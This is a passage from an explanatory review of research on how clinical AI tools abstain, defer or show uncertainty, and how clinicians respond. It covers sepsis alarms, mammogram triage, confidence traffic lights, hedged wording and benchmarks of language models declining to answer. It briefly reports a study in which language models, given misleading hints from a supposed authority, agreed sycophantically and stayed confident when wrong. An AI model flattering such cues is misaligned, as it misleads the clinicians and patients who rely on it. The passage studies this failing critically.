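| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions removed most of the model's benefit at triage, where it was better than the clinicians, and prevented most of the damage at discharge, where it was worse. In Boston, however, the clinicians would have done even better without the model. A hospital therefore needs to know how its own staff compare with a model before it decides whether to use it and whether to hide any of its predictions.

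To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared error rates between groups defined by race, age and sex:

unfairness = ½ × gap in true positive rates + ½ × gap in false positive rates

Suppose the team correctly identifies 80% of high-risk patients under 50 and 70% of those over 50, with false alarm rates of 10% and 14% respectively. The unfairness score is the average of the two gaps, 0.10 and 0.04, which is 0.07. With the realistic model, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer than showing all predictions. Where clinicians outperformed the model, they were usually at least as fair on their own.

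Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab are more pessimistic, concluding in a post that selective classification is rarely a good way to close accuracy gaps between groups. The two findings are compatible because the Stanford researchers studied the model's accuracy on the cases it answers, whereas Brown and colleagues scored the final decisions for all patients, including those the simulated clinician made alone.

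The simulation's weak point is its assumption that, when the system hid a prediction, the simulated clinician would do exactly what the original clinician had done. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment calls that assumption into question. If real doctors treat less often when the system declines to answer, and it declines more often for one group, that group will miss more treatments, which the simulation could not have detected.

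Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people interpret a missing prediction, but they describe two risks. Doctors might ignore a tool that works only some of the time, or they might learn that the system hides its bad predictions and conclude that the ones it shows must be right. The second habit would become dangerous if the patient population changed and the auditor began to let errors through. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study showed no sign of ignoring the remaining scores, but six cases are too few for either habit to develop.

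### Photographs that a machine could not read

Some AI systems already in use decline to answer. Clinics in Thailand, for example, screened patients for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, with a system that rejected eye photographs too poor to assess. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected how well the model performed and how the nurses worked.

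A rejected photograph is a different problem from an uncertain choice between pneumonia and heart failure. The nurse can try taking a better photograph. If that fails, she needs a specialist to see the patient, because she can't make the judgement herself. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to escalation than to abstention, and the burden it creates depends on how far away the specialist is.

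A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports outcomes for 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor vision or photographs that could not be graded. That total combines patients who probably had eye disease with patients whose photographs could not be graded, so it does not show how many referrals resulted from the system declining to grade. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The study shows that a system that rejects some images can work within a national programme, but it had no comparison group in which the system had to grade every photograph.

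A rule that has the AI decline poor-quality images can seem prudent in a laboratory but create extra work in a clinic. Researchers can see how much only by watching the nurses, which is why the fieldwork is useful here. Interviews can't show whether that work prevented enough wrong results to justify it.

### A sepsis alarm with a third answer

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records, returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk when a patient's data are unlike its training data, for example because of errors in the record. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments, mainly to reduce false alarms (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). The model makes repeated predictions during a patient's stay, so it may still give a risk after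 an indeterminate result.

Across more than six million of these predictions, the result was indeterminate about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for those with it. If 100 of every 1,000 predictions concerned a patient with sepsis, about 8 of those 100 would be indeterminate, along with about 180 of the other 900. About 4% of the indeterminate results (8 of 188) would then concern a patient with sepsis, compared with 10% of all predictions.

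In this example, an abstention makes sepsis less likely, whereas in the pneumonia example it made the disease more likely. A nurse who treated "indeterminate" as a warning would usually be wrong, but treating it as an all-clear would mean missing the septic patients among the 188. The right response depends on rates that nurses can't work out from the word alone.

COMPOSER has also been linked to fewer deaths. According to Physician's Weekly, Boussina and colleagues compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments introduced it, using data on 6,217 adults with sepsis from January 2021 to April 2023. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, a relative fall of 17%, which implies a drop from about 11% to about 9%. Compliance with the recommended package of sepsis care rose by 5.0 percentage points.

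A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and these dates include much of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals changed in many ways. Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, its early warnings could be the reason. Its "indeterminate" output may have helped indirectly, by preventing false alarms that would have led staff to ignore the real ones. Separating these two effects would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that always gave a risk score.

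If a hospital's alarm system shows only high-risk warnings, a patient whose data the model could not interpret looks the same as one it rated as low-risk. Clinicians would then have good reason to mistake the absence of a warning for reassurance. Teaching them what deferrals mean would not help, because they would not know that one had occurred. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by stating each deferral on the screen.

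### Mammograms without a label

The PRAIM study (2025) examined a similar arrangement in breast screening. The AI labelled only the mammograms it was most certain about, and radiologists read the rest as usual, without a label.

If an AI system labels mainly the clearest mammograms, a radiologist can learn something from a missing label. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the system labels 600 examinations as normal, including one cancer. The other 400 contain five cancers, a rate of 1.25%, about twice the overall rate of 0.6%. A radiologist who recognises this may slow down for the unlabelled images, as Bondi and colleagues think their participants did, and may also hurry through those labelled normal.

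Any difference in the number of cancers found with and without such a system combines these effects with the direct benefit of correct labels. A higher detection rate would be a good reason to adopt the system as a whole, but it would not show that radiologists read unlabelled mammograms as well as they would without AI. To measure that, researchers would have to take the mammograms the system leaves unlabelled and compare how well radiologists read them with the system on and off.

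## Do confidence scores, colours and hedged wording change reliance?

An unsure system can also give its best answer and show how uncertain it is, using a percentage, a colour, a shaded map or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The doctor still sees an answer that may be right, and has a reason to check it. In a 2026 trial, physicians reasoned better when ChatGPT's advice came with a rating and a traffic light. Other studies suggest that these signals can also make a wrong answer more persuasive when it is shown with high confidence.

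### A traffic light on ChatGPT's advice

After their trial of flawed advice, Qazi and colleagues ran a second trial to test warning cues and posted the results in June 2026. They randomised 72 physicians trained in using language models. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each one. Three recommendations were sound, and the other three contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted.

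The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for each case. Under the rule Qazi and colleagues preregistered, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings sets the colour. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that ChatGPT scores 85% on the standard tests.

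| Light | Average confidence of the three models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests | 70% |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | 92% |
| Green | 100% | 100% |

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The scores depend heavily on the final diagnosis. According to the copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the most accurate diagnosis earns 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct next step earns one.

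The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it doesn't show how the cues affected each kind. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. But the warnings may have led physicians to reject some sound advice. If that lowered scores on the sound cases by five points, the gain on the flawed cases was about 20.

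This matters because advice in a clinic should be wrong much less than half the time. With a gain of 20 points on flawed advice and a loss of five on sound advice, the cues would do more harm than good if fewer than one in five recommendations were flawed. The cues could also help when advice is sound, since an orange or green light might persuade a hesitant doctor to accept a correct answer.

In the team's first trial, planting errors in half of the recommendations lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer version of ChatGPT and different physicians. The second trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with the cues did better than they would have alone.

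The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more dependable than it would be in practice. Another model can probably spot a mistake planted by a researcher more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. One of the three models that rated the advice had also produced it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gave language models misleading hints from a supposed authority and found that they could be just as confident when they were wrong.

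### When a confident answer is wrong

Confidence scores that lower clinicians' trust in doubtful answers usually raise their trust in the other answers, including wrong ones. Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 healthcare professionals to diagnose breast cancer cases online with AI help. When confidence scores were low, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores substantially increased trust but led to overreliance, which lowered diagnostic accuracy.

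The experiment was an interrupted time series, in which the same people use successive versions of a tool, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Features other than the confidence score also varied. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which also covers 28 clinicians and a breast cancer tool, describes four versions with increasingly detailed explanations. Its participants had various roles in breast cancer care, but 28 people are too few to tell whether specialists and other staff respond differently.

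In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were also more likely to accept advice when a citation seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong.

A confidence score can help overall while making some errors more dangerous. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without scores, a doctor follows 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. With scores, she follows 90% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones.

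| Display | Wrong answers marked high confidence | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | – | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 |
| Informative score (70 answers marked high) | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 66 of 80 |
| Overconfident score (95 answers marked high) | 17 of 20 | about 17 of 20 | about 71 of 80 |

The informative score improves both results, but it also makes the doctor more likely to follow each of the five errors marked as high confidence (90% instead of 75%). The overconfident score makes her follow both wrong and right answers more often. Since this AI is usually right, she might still make fewer mistakes overall. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study, not specific to medicine, in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

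A designer could not safely exaggerate confidence scores to improve decisions. An exaggerated score can help people who reject too much good advice, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. But it would harm a doctor who already follows the system too closely, and it would hide the cases in which she most needs a warning.

Telling users that the scores are unreliable does not solve the problem either, since they still have to guess which answers are wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports two experiments outside medicine in which people could not adjust their trust to an AI with misleading confidence scores. When told that the scores were miscalibrated, people followed overconfident advice less often. But they also distrusted the AI's predictions more and ignored more good advice, so their results with the AI did not improve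 significantly.

### Higher trust and quicker reviews

Some studies of uncertainty displays treat higher trust as a success. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. The model makes 150 predictions for each scan, with random parts of the network switched off, and colours the places where the result is uncertain. Surgeons could use such an outline to plan how much tissue to remove.

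Nine physicians each reviewed 30 outlines, half of them with the coloured map.

| Average result | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences are statistically significant. Trust rose most among the most junior physicians (0.9 points) and least among the most senior (0.4), but there were only three physicians at each level, so this gap could reflect individual differences.

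None of these measures shows whether the physicians judged the outlines correctly. The researchers had chosen ten good outlines, ten middling and ten poor. Ideally, the map would have raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones, but the published figures combine all three groups. The map doesn't change the outlines, so physicians may have rated their quality higher because it made the AI's work look better. Quicker reviews are an improvement only if physicians save time on the good outlines without skimming the poor ones.

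The map did contain useful information. The model mislabelled 2.1% of pixels in the scans with the least uncertainty and 18.4% in those with the most. In four of the five cases where the outline was badly wrong, the map highlighted the faulty area. These figures do not measure whether a physician noticed the fault or would have corrected it.

Duan and colleagues suggest that scans below a preset level of uncertainty could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. In their test on scans from two other hospitals, about one in ten outlines below that level was unreliable by their own standard. If doctors learned to approve such scans quickly, surgeons could end up using the unreliable outlines.

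### Accuracy on similar patients

A confidence score is the model's estimate of its own reliability, so a model that is badly wrong about a patient may also be wrong about its chance of error. A designer could instead show how often the model has been right about similar patients.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways to communicate an AI's performance. Showing participants how the AI had performed on past cases like the current one improved their decisions, most of all when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The article draws lessons for physicians, but its summary of the experiment does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the result should not count as evidence of what doctors do.

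Suppose a tool diagnoses 85% of its patients correctly and puts the breathless man's probability of pneumonia at 90%. Both figures are reasons for the doctor to accept the diagnosis. But the hospital's records include 50 earlier patients with a fever, swollen ankles and a similar X-ray whom the tool diagnosed with pneumonia, and only 28 of them had it. She can see from this 56% accuracy that the tool does badly with this combination of findings, even though its confidence is high.

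The method needs enough past patients with confirmed diagnoses, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. If the man had had a lung transplant, the hospital might have only three comparable patients, and two right answers out of three would be weak evidence that the answer for him was right. The display could at least show the doctor how few comparable patients there were.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also reviews earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust much more than its confidence in each prediction did. This is compatible with the new result because overall accuracy is the same for every patient, so it can raise or lower trust in general without helping anyone pick out the wrong answers. The Pakistani team's trial tested the traffic light and the accuracy statement only together, but if physicians respond in the same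 way, the traffic light was probably the more useful of the two.

Participants in the 272-person study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. A hospital that asked its doctors which display they found clearest might therefore choose the wrong one.

### Percentages and frequencies

People, including physicians, often misread probabilities. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether people use AI confidence better when they see it as a frequency. The 50 participants, none trained in diagnosing skin cancer, each judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI classified 12 of the 15 images correctly.

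One group saw no confidence figure. Another saw the model's raw confidence, such as 82%, and a third saw a calibrated version, such as 72%. The last group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency: of 100 similar images, the AI would label 72 benign, and 51 of those would really be benign.

People in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001), but confidence had no detectable effect on switching in the two percentage groups. The frequency display differed in more than format, because it gave two proportions. A reader who noticed "51" and "100" might have thought the diagnosis was almost as likely to be wrong as right. The experiment therefore does not show that a simpler phrase, such as "right in 7 of 10 similar cases", would work as well.

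The frequency format also did not reduce overreliance. The table covers decisions in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence figure | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72), and the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or harm. Following the model's confidence more closely might not have helped, because its raw confidence was 94% on one of its three errors and 82% on another. In the 94% case, the AI labelled a cancer benign, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. Participants who trusted that confidence had more reason to give up their correct answer.

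A low score may also do little when the doctor already agrees with the AI. When the AI gave the same answer as the participant, the participant changed it in only 6 of 375 decisions. Those who kept their answer became more confident in it, by an average of 14 points out of 100. If a doctor has already settled on pneumonia, she may take the same answer from the AI as support, even when its confidence score is low.

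### "I'm not sure, but"

Language models can express doubt in words, which people may find easier to understand than numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of hedge in an experiment with 404 lay participants from an online work platform. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, which were right for four questions and wrong for four.

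In the two groups with hedges, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase expressing uncertainty. One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but".

| Display | Final answer matched the AI's | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
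| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with unhedged answers, the first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the impersonal ones had no significant effect on either. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the word "I" matters. But people who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future than people in either of the other AI groups.

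The researchers added hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more wary of the system in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% on those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both were well above the 63.9% accuracy of people who never saw a hedge.

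Being wary of every answer helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but with an AI that was right nine times in ten, it might lead people to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Even in this experiment, people given hedged answers did no better than people without AI, who searched the internet for 93% of the questions. Most people given AI answers did not search for themselves.

A doctor who sees the same phrase every day may also stop noticing it. Eight questions in one sitting can't show how long the extra caution lasts, or whether people would learn to ignore uninformative hedges.

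### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others. A language model might correctly link a breathless man's fever to a possible infection but have little basis for dismissing his swollen ankles. Marking only the doubtful part could show the doctor what to check.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 lay participants, all with university degrees and none with a medical job. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that answered four of them correctly. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, or individual words shaded in darker red for greater uncertainty.

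| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement was higher both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This may be because people took unshaded words as confirmed, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

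Word shading can also mislead because it shows how likely the model was to choose each word. A word in a true sentence may have a low probability because either "often" or "usually" would fit, and every word in a false sentence may have a high one. Kim and colleagues point out that users may expect an uncertainty figure to mean something else, since they mostly want to know whether the answer is correct.

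By contrast, participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked on the AI's sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when no uncertainty was shown, and they also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Their accuracy did not rise, nor did it fall significantly. Participants were also less confident in their own answers when they saw the diagram or the single percentage.

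The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The percentages came from asking the model how sure it was, while the shading came from its word probabilities, and each display had its own layout. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how developers would build such displays in practice. The differences also mean that the results apply to these three designs and do not establish how much detail is best.

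### Updating the doctor's own estimate

A doctor who sees an AI's probability still has to decide how to combine it with her own estimate. If she thinks the breathless man has a 20% chance of pneumonia and the screen shows 45%, she might keep her estimate, adopt the AI's or choose a number in between. In a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the software would combine the two estimates for the doctor.

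UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* is due to enrol 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history. They will then see a simulated AI output, which will be deliberately misleading in half the cases, and revise their estimates.

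The trial shows the AI's result either as an ordinary probability or as an update of the clinician's own estimate, each with or without a 95% interval. The update applies Bayes' theorem, as in the earlier example of abstentions, by multiplying the clinician's odds by a number called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the AI's evidence for pneumonia has a likelihood ratio of 4. A doctor who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, so the screen would show her 50%. A doctor who starts at 5% would see about 17%, and one who starts at 60% would see about 86%.

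Combining the AI's result with the doctor's own estimate could protect a doctor who has good reason to doubt pneumonia, because one misleading result would not replace her estimate with a high number. It could also make a misleading result harder to reject, since the new figure looks like a refinement of her own judgement. If the AI had also used the patient's history, the combined figure would count that history twice.

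Researchers will be able to compare each clinician's estimates before and after the AI output to see who gave up a correct opinion and who corrected a wrong one. But the planned sample size is based on each display's average effect on diagnostic accuracy. 100 participants may be too few to show whether updates or intervals protect clinicians from misleading advice, which is a secondary question. All four versions also include a probability, so the trial can't show whether a probability is better than a plain answer. As of May 2026, UCSF had not started recruiting, and the trial has no results.

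## Do language models list options and decline at the right times?

A language model can write the text for any of the displays described so far, but the display helps only if that text expresses doubt about the cases the model gets wrong. In tests published in 2026, models usually chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing, and they rarely produced a fully correct differential diagnosis. Some of these tests were harsher than ordinary clinical use. The newest model in the two tests of declining to answer was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

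### When the right answer is not among the options

If a doctor asks a model whether a breathless man has pneumonia or COPD when he has heart failure, the model should reject both. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in this situation by altering multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams, US licensing exams and a series of difficult real cases in the journal JAMA. Fifteen were open models of various sizes, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

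The researchers varied the number of wrong options from one to four. They also replaced the right answer with an option to decline, worded as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

Extra options made the models less accurate even when the right answer was present. Adding a second wrong option lowered the largest Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy by 7 points on the licensing questions and 10 on the JAMA cases. Some loss is unavoidable, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

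Removing the correct answer hurt performance more. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 declined to answer the JAMA cases when only the three wrong options remained.

| Wording of the option to decline | GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | About 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in only 30% of these cases, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and several open models chose it less often than chance. GPT-5.2 also declined less often as the number of wrong options grew, and the rate at which it declined fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

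"None of the Above" is the fairest of the three tests. If a model identifies heart failure, the absence of that option is no reason for it to choose "I don't know". In a clinic it could write "heart failure", but the multiple-choice format prevented this.

Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by telling the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. On the JAMA cases, the 17 models chose a wrong answer 71% of the time on average and "I don't know" only 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases, although it was often wrong.

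The researchers also warn that merely offering "I don't know" as an option can increase wrong answers. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is mixed. Its wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on the licensing questions. When it reasoned step by step before answering, they fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on the licensing questions. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each source, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

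Larger models generally had a wider gap between accuracy and willingness to decline, which Guo and colleagues call the "humility deficit". Higher accuracy alone can widen this gap, so a wider gap does not prove that larger models decline less. Guo and colleagues suspect that training that rewards models for being helpful causes the deficit, but they did not test this.

### Warnings in the question

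Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 of the Indian exam questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Each question appeared in four versions with the same clinical details and answer options. The first had no warning, the second noted that some details might be incomplete, and the third warned of ambiguous or missing information. The fourth said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and asked for a cautious answer.

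The warnings had little effect on accuracy or average confidence. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with no warning and 84% with the strongest one, and its average confidence fell from 81% to 80%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right about half the time but never averaged less than 97% confidence.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to respond to uncertainty. This is too harsh a judgment of GPT-5. The warnings removed no information and did not make its answers less accurate, so lowering its confidence would have made it less well calibrated. The warnings should have had more effect on the overconfident models, and they did have some effect on two of them. With the strongest warning, the share of questions answered wrongly with high confidence fell from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

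In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

When the right answer was absent, GPT-5 still answered 81% of the questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5's average confidence was 69%, about 12 percentage points lower than when the right answer was present. It was highly confident in fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with more than two-thirds for GPT-4o.

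A system that hid every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or less would therefore have hidden most of GPT-5's errors, even though GPT-5 seldom declined to answer on its own. It would probably also have hidden many correct answers, since GPT-5's confidence averaged only about 81% on the unaltered questions. A designer would have to measure how many errors and correct answers are hidden before choosing a threshold.

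The option to decline was also misleading, because the question often contained enough information to identify the right answer, which the researchers had removed from the list. A model that identified that answer would have been wrong to report insufficient information. Removing a key test result from the question would better test whether a model detects missing information.

### Complete lists are hard to produce

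The competing-options summary requires a model to list the plausible diagnoses before there is enough evidence to choose one. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested this with 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages and asked for a differential diagnosis, suitable tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

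*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's press release about the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper itself makes a slightly weaker claim about the differential, giving failure rates "often exceeding 0.80".

A failure here means any mistake on a question that asked the model to select every correct option. A list with four of five correct diagnoses failed, as did a list with all five and one extra. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would still fail about 80% of the time. Final diagnosis questions probably had fewer correct options, which made them easier to answer perfectly.

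The gap is smaller, but still large, on a measure that does not require a perfect list. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnoses than on final diagnoses. A doctor would most want a list at the differential diagnosis stage.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on single answers. Their failure rate can't establish this, because it counts lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short. The two errors have different consequences. A list without heart failure could leave the breathless man untreated, while an unlikely extra diagnosis might only take up a few seconds or lead to an unnecessary test.

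The researchers also switched off optional reasoning settings and web search, so the models might do better in ordinary use. Models designed for reasoning scored higher overall than the others (0.76 versus 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards balanced performance across the stages). The study had no clinicians for comparison, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would have produced a perfect list.

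### Getting a confidence value out of a language model

A designer who wants to show or hide a model's answer according to its confidence can obtain a value in three main ways:

- **Asking:** the model states a number from 0 to 100 for its own answer.
- **Token probabilities:** software reads the probability the model gave to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it wrote the answer.
- **Agreement:** software asks the same question several times and measures how similar the answers are.

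These methods can give very different results. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer from the options, LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probabilities put the chosen option at only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random guess among four. OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for GPT-5, so a hospital that buys a closed model may have to use one of the other two methods.

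In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 versions of these methods on 583 cases. They revealed each case in six steps, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record, and asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis at every step.

The table shows the method of each type that the researchers selected as strongest. Each score is the chance that a correct diagnosis had a higher confidence value than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

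| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Agreement | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, synthetic patients | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1, exam cases | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic patients | – | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, doctor–patient dialogues | – | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, exam cases | – | 0.667 | 0.642 |

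Asking the model for its confidence worked best on the patients and dialogues, and the other methods worked best on the exam cases, but no method was reliable on all of them. Even with GPT-4.1's best result, 0.682, the wrong diagnosis would have the higher confidence in almost a third of pairs of one correct and one wrong diagnosis.

Averaging token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in long medical terms. In one example, Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a term it wrote as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but gave the rest high probabilities once "Ant" was written. The average was 0.754, which made a doubtful diagnosis look fairly safe. If the first token had a probability of 10% and the other four had 92% each, the average would be about 76%, but the probability of the whole term, found by multiplying them, would be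 only 7%.

Agreement between repeated answers fails to reveal uncertainty when a model makes the same guess every time. A patient who reports only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia. If the model's training favours flu, it may answer "flu" in all ten runs, even though a fever alone is too little evidence to choose between the three.

Asking a model for its confidence can also seem more reliable than it is. On the synthetic patients, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly in step with its accuracy as it received more information, with a correlation of 0.989. But this correlation compares averages at six levels of information. A model can become more confident as it gets more information and still separate poorly the patients it diagnoses correctly from those it gets wrong, and the same method scored only 0.682 on that measure.

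### How HealthBench scores an unsure answer

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that developers use to test how models respond to patients and professionals. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty, and another is asking for missing context. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. The score is

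points earned / total of the positive points available

with any negative result counted as zero.

Suppose the criteria for the breathless man give 8 points for naming both pneumonia and heart failure, give 7 for suggesting a test to tell them apart, and subtract 6 for presenting one diagnosis as certain. A reply that names both diseases but suggests no test scores 8 out of 15, or 53%. If it also presents pneumonia as certain, it scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

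The points depend on what the physicians thought the user needed. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a user who demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to provide more information. The criteria award 5 points for suitable hedging and 5 for a reply that answers the question and recommends professional advice. These criteria suit a patient at home, but a doctor asking about a patient's headache would learn nothing from advice to see a professional.

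HealthBench also labels some conversations by the source of their uncertainty. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, which someone could fix. "Irreducible" uncertainty means that medicine has no clear answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined how often physicians disagreed about whether a response met a criterion.

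| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
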